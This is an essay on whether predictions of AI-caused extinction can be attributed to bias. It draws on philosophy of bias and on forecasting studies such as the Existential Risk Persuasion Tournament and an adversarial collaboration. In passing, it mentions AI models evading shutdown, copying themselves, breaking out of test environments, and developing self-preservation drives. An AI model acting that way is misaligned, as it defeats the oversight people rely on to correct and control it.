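Some critics rely on their own good judgment, as the philosopher Richard Fumerton admits he does with colleagues who disagree with him. He thinks he has more self-knowledge than many other academics and is therefore more neutral, though he realizes that saying so risks "sounding like a bit of a jerk." Ballantyne calls this the self-exculpating strategy. The critic reasons that one side has made a mistake because of bias and that, since he is not biased, it must be the other side.

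Neither premise includes the claim that the forecast is wrong, but both are hard to establish. If LeCun used this argument against Hubinger, he would have to rule out other explanations for their disagreement, such as a difference in evidence. Hubinger works at Anthropic and may have seen models that LeCun has not. LeCun would also need to know that he himself is unbiased, and he can't find that out by examining his own thoughts.

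Ballantyne explains why with an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. A pilot called Earhart is flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet. She knows that people at this height often get too little oxygen, which makes their reasoning unreliable even though it still seems sound to them. She calculates how much fuel she has left. Rechecking the sum can't reassure her, because if she lacks oxygen, she will probably check it as badly as she did it. She needs something like an oxygen detector, which doesn't depend on her own reasoning.

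The physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues tested this effect on themselves in the early twentieth century. Two scientists sat in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. They intended to stay for an hour at the lowest pressure they could tolerate without serious impairment. People outside saw that the two had turned blue and could hardly stand, so they opened an emergency tap. The notes from inside the chamber include a barely legible complaint that "some bastard has turned tap."

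A biased judgment feels like any other to the person making it. Trying to be fair doesn't solve the problem, because people remember the effort and take it as evidence that they succeeded. Psychologists recommend arguing against your own first opinion, but people who do this often end up more convinced that they were right. Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, who studied how people try to correct their own biases, were pessimistic even about psychologists who know the research.

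Introspection can occasionally reveal bias. Someone umpiring a children's baseball game may notice how hard it was to call a third strike on his own child. A forecaster might likewise notice that she felt disappointed when an AI model passed a safety test, and she should worry that this disappointment reflects a bias. But if she felt no disappointment, she still couldn't conclude that she was unbiased.

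A forecaster or a critic could instead use a record of past predictions that somebody else has scored. Without such an outside check, neither has much basis for claiming to be neutral. The philosopher Diego Machuca argues that people in real disputes know too little about their own or their opponents' reliability to settle who is right by trusting themselves, and he favors suspending judgment. Ballantyne's conclusion is milder. He thinks people should be less confident in their controversial opinions, because they can't dismiss their opponents as often as they would like. That would bring Hubinger's and LeCun's views somewhat closer together.

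### Why opponents look biased

Christensen wants evidence of bias that doesn't depend on who is right about the subject. The Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, argues that our views about who is biased often depend on our views about the subject, and that they ought to. (He is not the Thomas Kelly who read Festinger's notes.)

Kelly of Princeton defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. He compares three archers. One usually hits the target. Another usually misses, but her arrows land anywhere around it. The third resembles a biased person, because a fault in his technique makes him miss low and to the left. For beliefs, the standard is often the truth. Statisticians likewise call a method biased when it tends to give results above or below the true value.

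To see that an archer misses low and to the left, an observer has to know where the target is. The same seems to apply to forecasters. Suppose that Hubinger's estimates are more alarming than LeCun's on several related questions, such as how quickly AI will improve and how often safety tests will miss a dangerous model. We can then apply the philosopher Kelly's account to them:

1. Someone is biased about a subject if his views depart from the truth systematically.
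2. LeCun believes his own estimates, so he must think that Hubinger's miss the truth.
3. If LeCun is right, all of Hubinger's estimates miss in the same direction, which is a systematic departure.
4. So LeCun must think that Hubinger is biased.

The philosopher Kelly says that in many disagreements we are "rationally required" to see our opponents as biased, even if all we know about them is how they disagree with us. On this view, LeCun could see Hubinger as biased without knowing anything about his fears, friends or income. A review in Public Discourse (2023) recounts Kelly's comparison with a devout student who believes his own religion but refuses to say that people of other religions are wrong. The student is inconsistent, because believing his own doctrines commits him to thinking that incompatible ones are mistaken.

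People do tend to reason in this way. Ballantyne cites a study in which American and Canadian students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more biased by self-interest than students who agreed with it thought he was. Psychologists usually treat this tendency as a mistake, but on the Princeton Kelly's account it may be reasonable. Kelly also thinks his account explains why people accused of bias often accuse their critics of bias in return. If Hubinger believes his estimates are accurate, he must think a critic who calls them biased has misjudged him, and he may well suspect that the critic's own bias is to blame.

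The philosopher Kelly also thinks that no improvement to our minds would let us reliably detect our own biases by looking inward. This seems to be because a person takes his own beliefs to be true, so he can't see them as missing the truth. We can imagine pilots who felt a sharp pain whenever their oxygen ran low, but Kelly thinks even God could not have given us a similar sense for bias.

I think the argument's step from error to bias is too quick. People who once believed that the sun goes around the earth made a consistent error, but they were following the evidence they had. LeCun could likewise regard Hubinger as a fair-minded man who has seen some misleading experiments. If we should judge a belief by whether it fits the believer's evidence, LeCun can't call Hubinger biased until he knows what evidence Hubinger has. The argument shows only that LeCun must think Hubinger's estimates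 are too high.

The first example in the philosopher Kelly's own book also suggests that we can suspect bias without first judging whether a claim is true. Plato suggested that true courage is most likely to be found among philosophers. This answer is implausible, but it is also suspicious because we would expect a philosopher to give it and hardly anyone else to. We can notice that without a theory of courage, just as we can be suspicious of Aksel's father without having heard Aksel play.

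A critic might soften the charge of bias by saying he means only that Hubinger tends towards alarm, as a loaded die tends towards six. The Princeton Kelly recognizes a sense of "biased" that implies no criticism. In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) argues against positing such a sense. Whoever is right, a critic who means only that Hubinger's estimates are higher than most people's has given us no reason to distrust those estimates.

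### When both sides make the accusation

If LeCun and Hubinger can each infer that the other is biased, their accusations give no one else evidence of bias, because each would make the accusation whether or not it was true. The philosopher Kelly's account also seems to bring back dogmatic dismissal, in which a person uses his own opinion as grounds for dismissing everyone who disagrees.

He answers that it matters who is in fact unbiased. An unbiased person, he argues, can rely on being unbiased to conclude that someone who disagrees with him is biased. He compares this to other reasoning that is acceptable even though it begs the question. For example, a person may reasonably conclude that he is not a brain in a vat because he has hands, although a skeptic would not grant that he has hands. He adds that someone in a good position can know things that someone in a bad position can't, even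 if they feel equally sure. A sober man can know that he is sober, although a drunk man may be just as confident of being sober.

Jonathan Matheson (2024), in *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question*, finds problems with both comparisons. He also appeals to what philosophers call the new evil demon intuition. In this thought experiment, someone has exactly your experiences, but a demon has made them all up. Many people feel that this person's beliefs are as reasonable as yours, even though nearly all of them are false. If so, a biased critic may be as reasonable as an unbiased one, provided everything seems the same to both. Being unbiased would then give someone no better right to dismiss opponents. In *Bias Defended* (2024), a reply to his critics, the Princeton philosopher Kelly maintains that an unbiased person is generally in a stronger position to resist doubts raised by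 disagreement.

The philosopher Kelly is surely right that unbiased people tend to make better judgments about who is biased. He suggests that this advantage grows over time, because people who start out unbiased continue to benefit from it, while those who start out biased fall into a vicious circle. But a reader trying to decide between Hubinger and LeCun doesn't know which of them has the advantage, or whether she has it herself, so Christensen's requirement is more useful to her.

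There is nevertheless something right in the idea that our view of a forecaster should depend on our view of the danger. Consider again the listener who starts with a 5 percent chance of danger and thinks it equally likely that the forecaster responds to the evidence (warning about 60 percent of dangerous technologies and 20 percent of harmless ones) or warns about 60 percent regardless. If d is the probability of danger that she starts with, then once he has given his warning, the probability that he is someone who warns regardless is

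(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × [0.6d + 0.2(1 − d)]) = 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.4d)

With d at 0.05, this comes to about 73 percent. If her neighbor knows the same things about the forecaster but starts out 95 percent sure that the technology is dangerous, his figure is about 51 percent. They disagree about how likely the forecaster is to be indiscriminate, and neither has made a mistake. If the technology is probably harmless, the warning was probably a false alarm, and people who warn regardless of the danger give more false alarms.

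The 7 percent that the listener reaches after the warning already allows for the possibility that the forecaster warns regardless. She would be wrong to reduce it further because she is now 73 percent confident that he does. That confidence comes partly from her initial doubt about the danger, so she would be counting the doubt twice. Likewise, LeCun can start from the belief that the danger is small and infer that Hubinger is probably biased, but he can't then cite that bias as a further reason to think the danger is small.

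### Plantinga's reply to Freud

Freud traced religious belief to wishes and declined to say whether it was true. Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, thinks that nobody can make this criticism while staying neutral about whether God exists. He argues for this in *The de Jure Question is not Independent of the de Facto Question*, a section of his book *Warranted Christian Belief*. The *de facto* question is whether a belief is true, and the *de jure* question is whether it is rational or otherwise acceptable to hold. Plantinga understands the *de jure* question as one about warrant, which he defines in *Rationality and public evidence* (2001) as what distinguishes knowledge from mere true belief. His argument runs roughly as follows:

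1. A belief has warrant only if it comes from a mental faculty that is working properly and aims at the truth.
2. If God exists, he probably created us with a natural tendency to recognize him, so belief in God typically comes from such a faculty.
3. If God does not exist, the belief probably comes from wishful thinking, as Freud held, or from some disorder of the individual or society, as Marx held.
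4. So whether the belief has warrant depends on whether God exists.
5. So anyone who says that it lacks warrant is presupposing that God does not exist.

Plantinga concludes that critics of religion have to argue that it is false, for example by pointing to the existence of evil. He allows that someone might one day think of a criticism that doesn't require this.

A forecaster of doom could try to borrow the argument. If AI is about to kill everyone, he might say, a healthy mind should be alarmed, so nobody can attribute his alarm to a disordered mind without first showing that AI is safe. This version fails because the danger could be real without being the cause of his alarm. If God exists, he has the power to make people believe in him and presumably wants them to, but a dangerous technology has no such power or wish. Suppose that an asteroid will hit the earth in 2031, and that a man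 believes this because a fortune-teller told him. His belief is true, but we can tell without checking for an asteroid that he has no good grounds for it.

A weaker version of the argument applies to some forecasters. If AI is dangerous, people who study it closely are more likely to come across signs of the danger, so Hubinger's alarm is more likely to have a good source if he is right than if he is wrong. This makes some diagnoses of him less probable, but someone could still support one without first settling whether AI is dangerous.

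The philosophers Dawes and Jong think that Plantinga's argument fails even for religion. In an abstract quoted in *Dawes and Jong on Defeating Christians* (exapologist, 2014), they say that a critic can offer a more plausible account of how the belief arises, one that shows the process is unreliable. This would challenge the believer's claim to warrant without first arguing that the belief is false.

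Jensen's sect shows how such a criticism can work. By 1995 all twenty of the sect's predictions had failed, so anyone could conclude that its method was unreliable before hearing the next date. Critics could have used this record to answer a loyal member who argued, in Plantinga's style, that if God had sent Jensen then the dates came from a reliable source, so nobody could call it irrational to believe in them without first showing that God had not sent him. Dawes and Jong have a harder task than Jensen's critics did, because belief in God doesn't produce dated predictions that people can check.

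### Which diagnoses depend on the size of the danger

We can test whether a diagnosis is independent of the forecast by asking whether it would still be correct if the catastrophe happened. Suppose AI does kill everyone in 2030. It would still be true that Coxon had owned equity in OpenAI when he gave his warning, but the claim that he had exaggerated would be false.

| What a critic says about a forecaster | Would it still be correct if the catastrophe happened? | What a critic would have to examine |
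|---|---|---|
| An institute pays her to warn people | Yes | The institute's accounts |
| Only half of the events she calls 90 percent likely happen | Yes | Her past forecasts |
| She changed her estimate when her employer complained | Yes | The dates of the complaint and the change |
| She exaggerates the danger | No | The danger |
| She treats a weak pressure as an irresistible one | Yes, if the catastrophe had another cause | The strength of the pressure |

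A critic can support the first three without any opinion about AI, but they are not equally informative. If we learn that an institute pays a forecaster to warn people, we should trust her less, but we don't know how much less. A record of scored forecasts can show the direction and size of her usual error. If she has called forty events 90 percent likely and only twenty of them have happened, we should treat her next 90 percent as something nearer 50. This assumes that she errs about extinction in the same way as about the events in her record, which a critic would have to argue for separately.

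Exaggerating a danger means presenting it as greater than it is, so a critic who says that Coxon exaggerates is already judging the danger himself. Words such as "alarmist," "hysterical" and "complacent" usually imply a similar judgment. They can usefully sum up a case that someone has already made, but they are not evidence for it.

Scott Alexander discusses a related trick in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019). He had suggested that people might oppose colonizing the moon because of "hidebound Luddite-ism," then wondered whether any such bias exists. Similarly, if he attributes support for government regulation of technology companies to "anti-tech populism," he may have found a bias, or he may only have renamed that support. Supporters could reply that their opponents are "knee-jerk technophiles." A critic who attributes predictions of doom to "doomerism" has the same problem, because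 the word seems to mean little more than a tendency to predict doom.

Some of these accusations have a second meaning that a critic can check. Suppose an executive tells reporters that the risk of extinction is 20 percent, but writes in a private email that he thinks it is 2 percent. The email shows that he is exaggerating what he believes, even if the true risk is 20 percent. A critic who means this kind of exaggeration should say so, because it is a charge of dishonesty and needs different evidence.

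Other diagnoses identify a particular step in the forecaster's reasoning. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace asks why so many people who fear extinction from AI have dismissed the idea of slowing it down. One of her explanations, a "weak guess," is that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any nonzero force as arbitrarily strong. On this account, they assume that any pressure to build AI systems with their own goals will produce extremely goal-directed systems extremely quickly, and they consider a regulation worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project. Grace calls this "a bad mental habit," but adds that her diagnosis is very possibly unfair.

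She wasn't trying to show that the danger is imaginary, since she was arguing that people should consider ways to avert it. Her remark can nevertheless weaken some predictions of doom. Many of them rely on a feedback loop, in which AI improves AI research, which then produces better AI. Suppose that the first improvement has a size of 1, and that each improvement leads to another one r times as large. If r is less than 1, all the improvements together add up to

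1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If each improvement in AI causes another r times as large, the total improvement is 2 times the first when r is 0.5, and 10 times the first when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. A forecaster who says only that there is a feedback loop has not shown that AI will improve without limit, because he also needs to show that r is at least 1. This objection is equally good whatever the forecaster's mental habits are.

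Grace also gives evidence that the pressure to develop technology is weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against a common streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The competition Coxon describes is real, but governments and scientists have held back valuable technologies before, so he would have to show that this pressure is too strong for them to resist.

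The forecaster can answer such objections with evidence about AI. He might measure how much recent models have sped up the research behind their successors, and argue that r is already close to 1 and rising. If he is right, he did not overrate the feedback loop, even if he overrated every other force that Grace mentions.

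## Studies of why forecasters disagree about catastrophe

If fear explains why some people expect AI to kill everyone, those people should also do worse than calm forecasters on questions with known answers, and their mistakes should mostly be too pessimistic. They should stick to their estimates even when they hear good counterarguments. But if forecasters disagree because they have different evidence or start from different assumptions, the worried ones could be as accurate as anyone else. They should be able to explain their opponents' arguments and name a finding that would change their minds.

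### The tournament of 2022

The closest thing to a test of these predictions is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a five-month contest that the Forecasting Research Institute opened in June 2022. Eighty of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers. The other 89 were superforecasters, whom the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes as people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants worked in teams and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the two groups were supposed to converge on good predictions but didn't.

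*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For the broader category of AI catastrophes, the medians were 12 and 2.13 percent. The paper also reports that experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for every possible cause of extinction, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. The experts might have gloomier temperaments, or people who already fear a danger might be more likely to study it. Neither explains why the gap was much wider for AI than for the other dangers.

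### Accuracy on questions with known answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these questions. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The researchers also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of the long-term risks and found correlations that were all close to zero.

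This is evidence against the idea that people who predict catastrophe, or people who dismiss it, are simply bad at forecasting. The questions weren't too easy or too random to reveal skill, because educated members of the public did far worse than either group. Still, the typical member of each group failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. A bias might also affect only judgments about extinction and leave a person's other forecasts accurate.

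The results on AI progress are more informative. Both groups had given probabilities for what AI would achieve on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
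| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Critics who think fear or hype distorts AI forecasts would expect the more worried group to overestimate AI progress. Both groups underestimated it, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, underestimated it more. All four results depend largely on how fast AI models improved, so they are closer to a single result that favored the experts by perhaps 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent. Someone who correctly foresees rapid progress can also still be wrong that it will kill anybody.

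The experts forecast climate technology less accurately than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Both groups were too optimistic, so fear can't explain these errors. The experts may have expected too much change in the fields they studied. That bias could also inflate forecasts of AI catastrophe, but it is different from the hysteria that critics allege.

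### Two months of argument

Alexander suggested that the tournament's participants had failed to agree because many of them were new to the arguments about AI extinction and had to consider them alongside a dozen other questions. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. They also recruited eleven worried participants, mostly AI safety researchers, starting with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The skeptics read background material on the danger, and most attended question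 sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent in the worried group and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the skeptics. The lowest final estimate in the worried group (2.4 percent) was still above the highest among the skeptics (2 percent).

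A critic could take this as evidence that both groups were too attached to their views to listen, and Rosenberg and colleagues mention research on motivated reasoning as a possible explanation. But when they asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the worried participants and the skeptics gave much the same ones. The researchers call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the disagreement, though they call it strong in their conclusion. Moderate seems right, since someone can repeat an argument accurately without appreciating how persuasive it is. Still, someone in denial or panic would presumably find even accurate repetition difficult.

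Six of the eleven people in the worried group also lowered their estimates and none raised them, which counts against a theory of runaway fear. Three of the six said they had lowered theirs because governments and the public were starting to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Their opponents hadn't persuaded them, but they had responded to good news, as people with a reasonable fear should.

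Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in one reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent said it was complicated. At least some of those scholars had new experiments to discuss, while the participants in the AI project mostly had one another's opinions. The AI participants' failure to converge could therefore reflect bias, but it is equally consistent with two groups of reasonable people who had already heard most of the arguments.

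### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their estimates. They collected about 250 ideas and asked for forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The median worried participant gave this a 25 percent chance, and the median skeptic gave it 1 percent.

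If the event happened, the median skeptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. If it didn't, the median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25 percent to about 23 percent. Both groups could therefore say what evidence would change their estimates, which would be hard for people whose fear or calm didn't respond to evidence. But the researchers calculated that learning whether the event happened would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

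Part of the reason is arithmetic. A forecaster's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, with each one weighted by how likely she is to reach it. If she now says 0.1 percent, and q is the chance that she will later say at least 1 percent, then

q × 1% ≤ 0.1%

so q can't be more than 10 percent. A skeptic who thought she was likely to become much more worried would already be contradicting herself, so we can't call her closed-minded just because she expects to stay where she is.

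People don't always change their minds as they say they will. The worried participants mostly said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, yet some of them lowered those estimates within weeks because of political attention to AI. Their answers also depended on how long they thought. Given ten minutes, most of them treated two deadly AI accidents, the second larger than the first, as a very bad sign. After about an hour on the question, the median participant said that such accidents would make catastrophe less likely. The incidents of summer 2026, when models broke out of their test environments, offer a better check on whether people change their minds as they predicted. These incidents come close to what the skeptics said would worry them, although escaping from a test is not the same as evading shutdown.

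Another crux was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. That change would reassure the worried group a great deal, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered said it would make no difference to them. The skeptics cared more about whether superforecasters would become worried. A critic could call this group loyalty. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that each side saw a change of mind among people it trusted as a sign of new evidence. We can't tell from the forecasts alone which explanation is right, because both group loyalty and sensible judgment of expertise would lead people to give more weight to those they already trust.

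### Agreement about the longer run

The worried participants were no gloomier than the skeptics on some questions, although pessimists by temperament should have been gloomier about nearly everything. Asked about the chance that people would misuse AI by 2100 in a way that made human life much more miserable, without killing everyone, the median worried participant said 2 percent and the median skeptic said 4 percent. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically important mental work by 2100 (88 percent for the worried group and 90 percent for the skeptics).

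The two groups came closest to agreeing when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included disasters short of extinction, such as the loss of half the world's population. The worried group put the chance of at least one such outcome at 40 percent, and the skeptics at 30 percent. The worried group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the centuries. When the researchers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

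These answers suggest that the two groups disagree more about speed than about whether the future is frightening. One skeptic remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." It is hard to attribute such a person's low estimate to denial, or the worried group's high estimate to general pessimism. A more specific bias could still affect the estimates. For example, someone who wanted to live at the climax of history would have a motive to expect AI to take over by 2045 rather than by 2450.

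### How worldviews affect what counts as evidence

In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, the journalist Sigal Samuel describes finding Yudkowsky and Soares's book alarmingly persuasive, then being persuaded too by people who think AI is a normal technology, like electricity. Samuel had trouble comparing the two positions and likens them to the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck, but never both at once. Although the title accuses only the doomers of selling a worldview, Samuel concludes that each side has one, made up of basic assumptions, evidence, ways of interpreting evidence and making predictions, and values.

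In the adversarial collaboration, both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that humanity, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within decades. The worried group thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would go on safely beside something much more intelligent, given how many large animals disappeared after humans arrived. The skeptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments, because the world usually turns out to be more complicated than a theory. The worried participants thought past cases were a poor guide to a technology without precedent.

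The choice of a starting point can matter more than any later step. Suppose that the outcome depends on five independent events, each with an even chance of going well. If humanity dies out only when all five go badly, the probability of extinction is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

If humanity survives only when all five go well, the probability of extinction is

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

One worried participant said that the skeptics listed the things that had to happen for humanity to go extinct, while the worried group listed the things that had to happen for it to survive. Neither method is a sign of a disordered mind. The choice between them depends on what advanced AI would do if nobody managed to control it, not on the forecasters' psychology.

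Two people can also weigh a piece of evidence identically and end up further apart. Suppose a safety test gives a result that is ten times as probable if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. A forecaster who started at 25 percent should move to 77 percent, and one who started at 0.1 percent should move to 1 percent. The gap between them grows from 25 percentage points to 76 although neither has made a mistake, so a failure to converge is weak evidence of bias. To reach 25 percent, the second forecaster would need evidence about 333 times as probable if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't.

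Forecasters may also disagree about what a result means. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether the risk would be higher or lower if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070. Each group of participants was divided, and overall ten said higher, eight said lower and four saw no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

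Samuel's account explains how reasonable people can disagree this much, but it doesn't show that both worldviews are sound. Samuel warns that an appealing story can conceal a faulty assumption, and recommends examining each story's assumptions. A critic who says only "that's just your worldview" is giving another diagnosis that could apply to anyone, so it doesn't show whose forecast is wrong.

Psychology may also help explain why someone holds one worldview over the other. Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but suggest some mixture of knowledge, training, personality and social incentives. They noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more reliably, so the skeptics may have been more conscientious. Some early readers of the report guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences, but the project measured neither trait.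 If the guesses are right, personality influences forecasts on both sides, and we would still need to know which trait leads to better ones, since a conscientious person might check an argument more carefully and an open-minded one might notice a danger that has no precedent.

### A survey of AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar division among 111 people who work on or study AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw future AI as an agent that may resist control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

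Field suggests that many skeptics may not know the research on AI safety. Sixty-three percent of survey respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence. Respondents were also asked about "scalable oversight," which means methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41 percent of everyone else.

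Attributing skepticism about AI risk to ignorance is kinder than attributing it to denial, but it still explains the skeptics rather than addressing their arguments, and the evidence for it is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowledge of the term accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. Field nevertheless calls the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern strong. The worry may also have come first, since people who fear AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Skeptics can also accuse the most concerned participants of ignorance, because those participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

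Field also gave each participant one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that didn't mention extinction. The warnings made no clear difference to participants' views. Field thinks people may have been defensive. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the survey could have detected only a large effect. An expert also has little reason to abandon an opinion after five minutes of reading. The adversarial collaboration was a much better test of whether ignorance explains skepticism. Its skeptics studied the arguments for weeks and could repeat them accurately, but their views hardly changed.

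### Who took part

All these studies may have missed the most biased forecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who could explain their views clearly and work with opponents, so anyone too frightened or too scornful to do that was unlikely to be among the 22. Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth replied. People already interested in AI safety were probably more likely to reply, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship program that Field also took part in. We can conclude that some worried people are accurate, well informed and responsive to news, which refutes the claim that none are, but we can't tell how common such people are among everyone who predicts that AI will kill us.

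Larger and longer studies could help explain why forecasters disagree. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of 339 experts who answer questions about AI roughly every month. Unlike a single survey, such a panel could show whether worried and unworried experts both adjust their forecasts when events surprise them.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent, so a yes would again favor the experts' forecasts about the speed of progress. The forecasts of extinction are much harder to score. The median expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Humanity's survival would barely count against that forecast, because the chance of surviving AI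 is 97 percent if the forecast is right and 100 percent if AI poses no risk of extinction.
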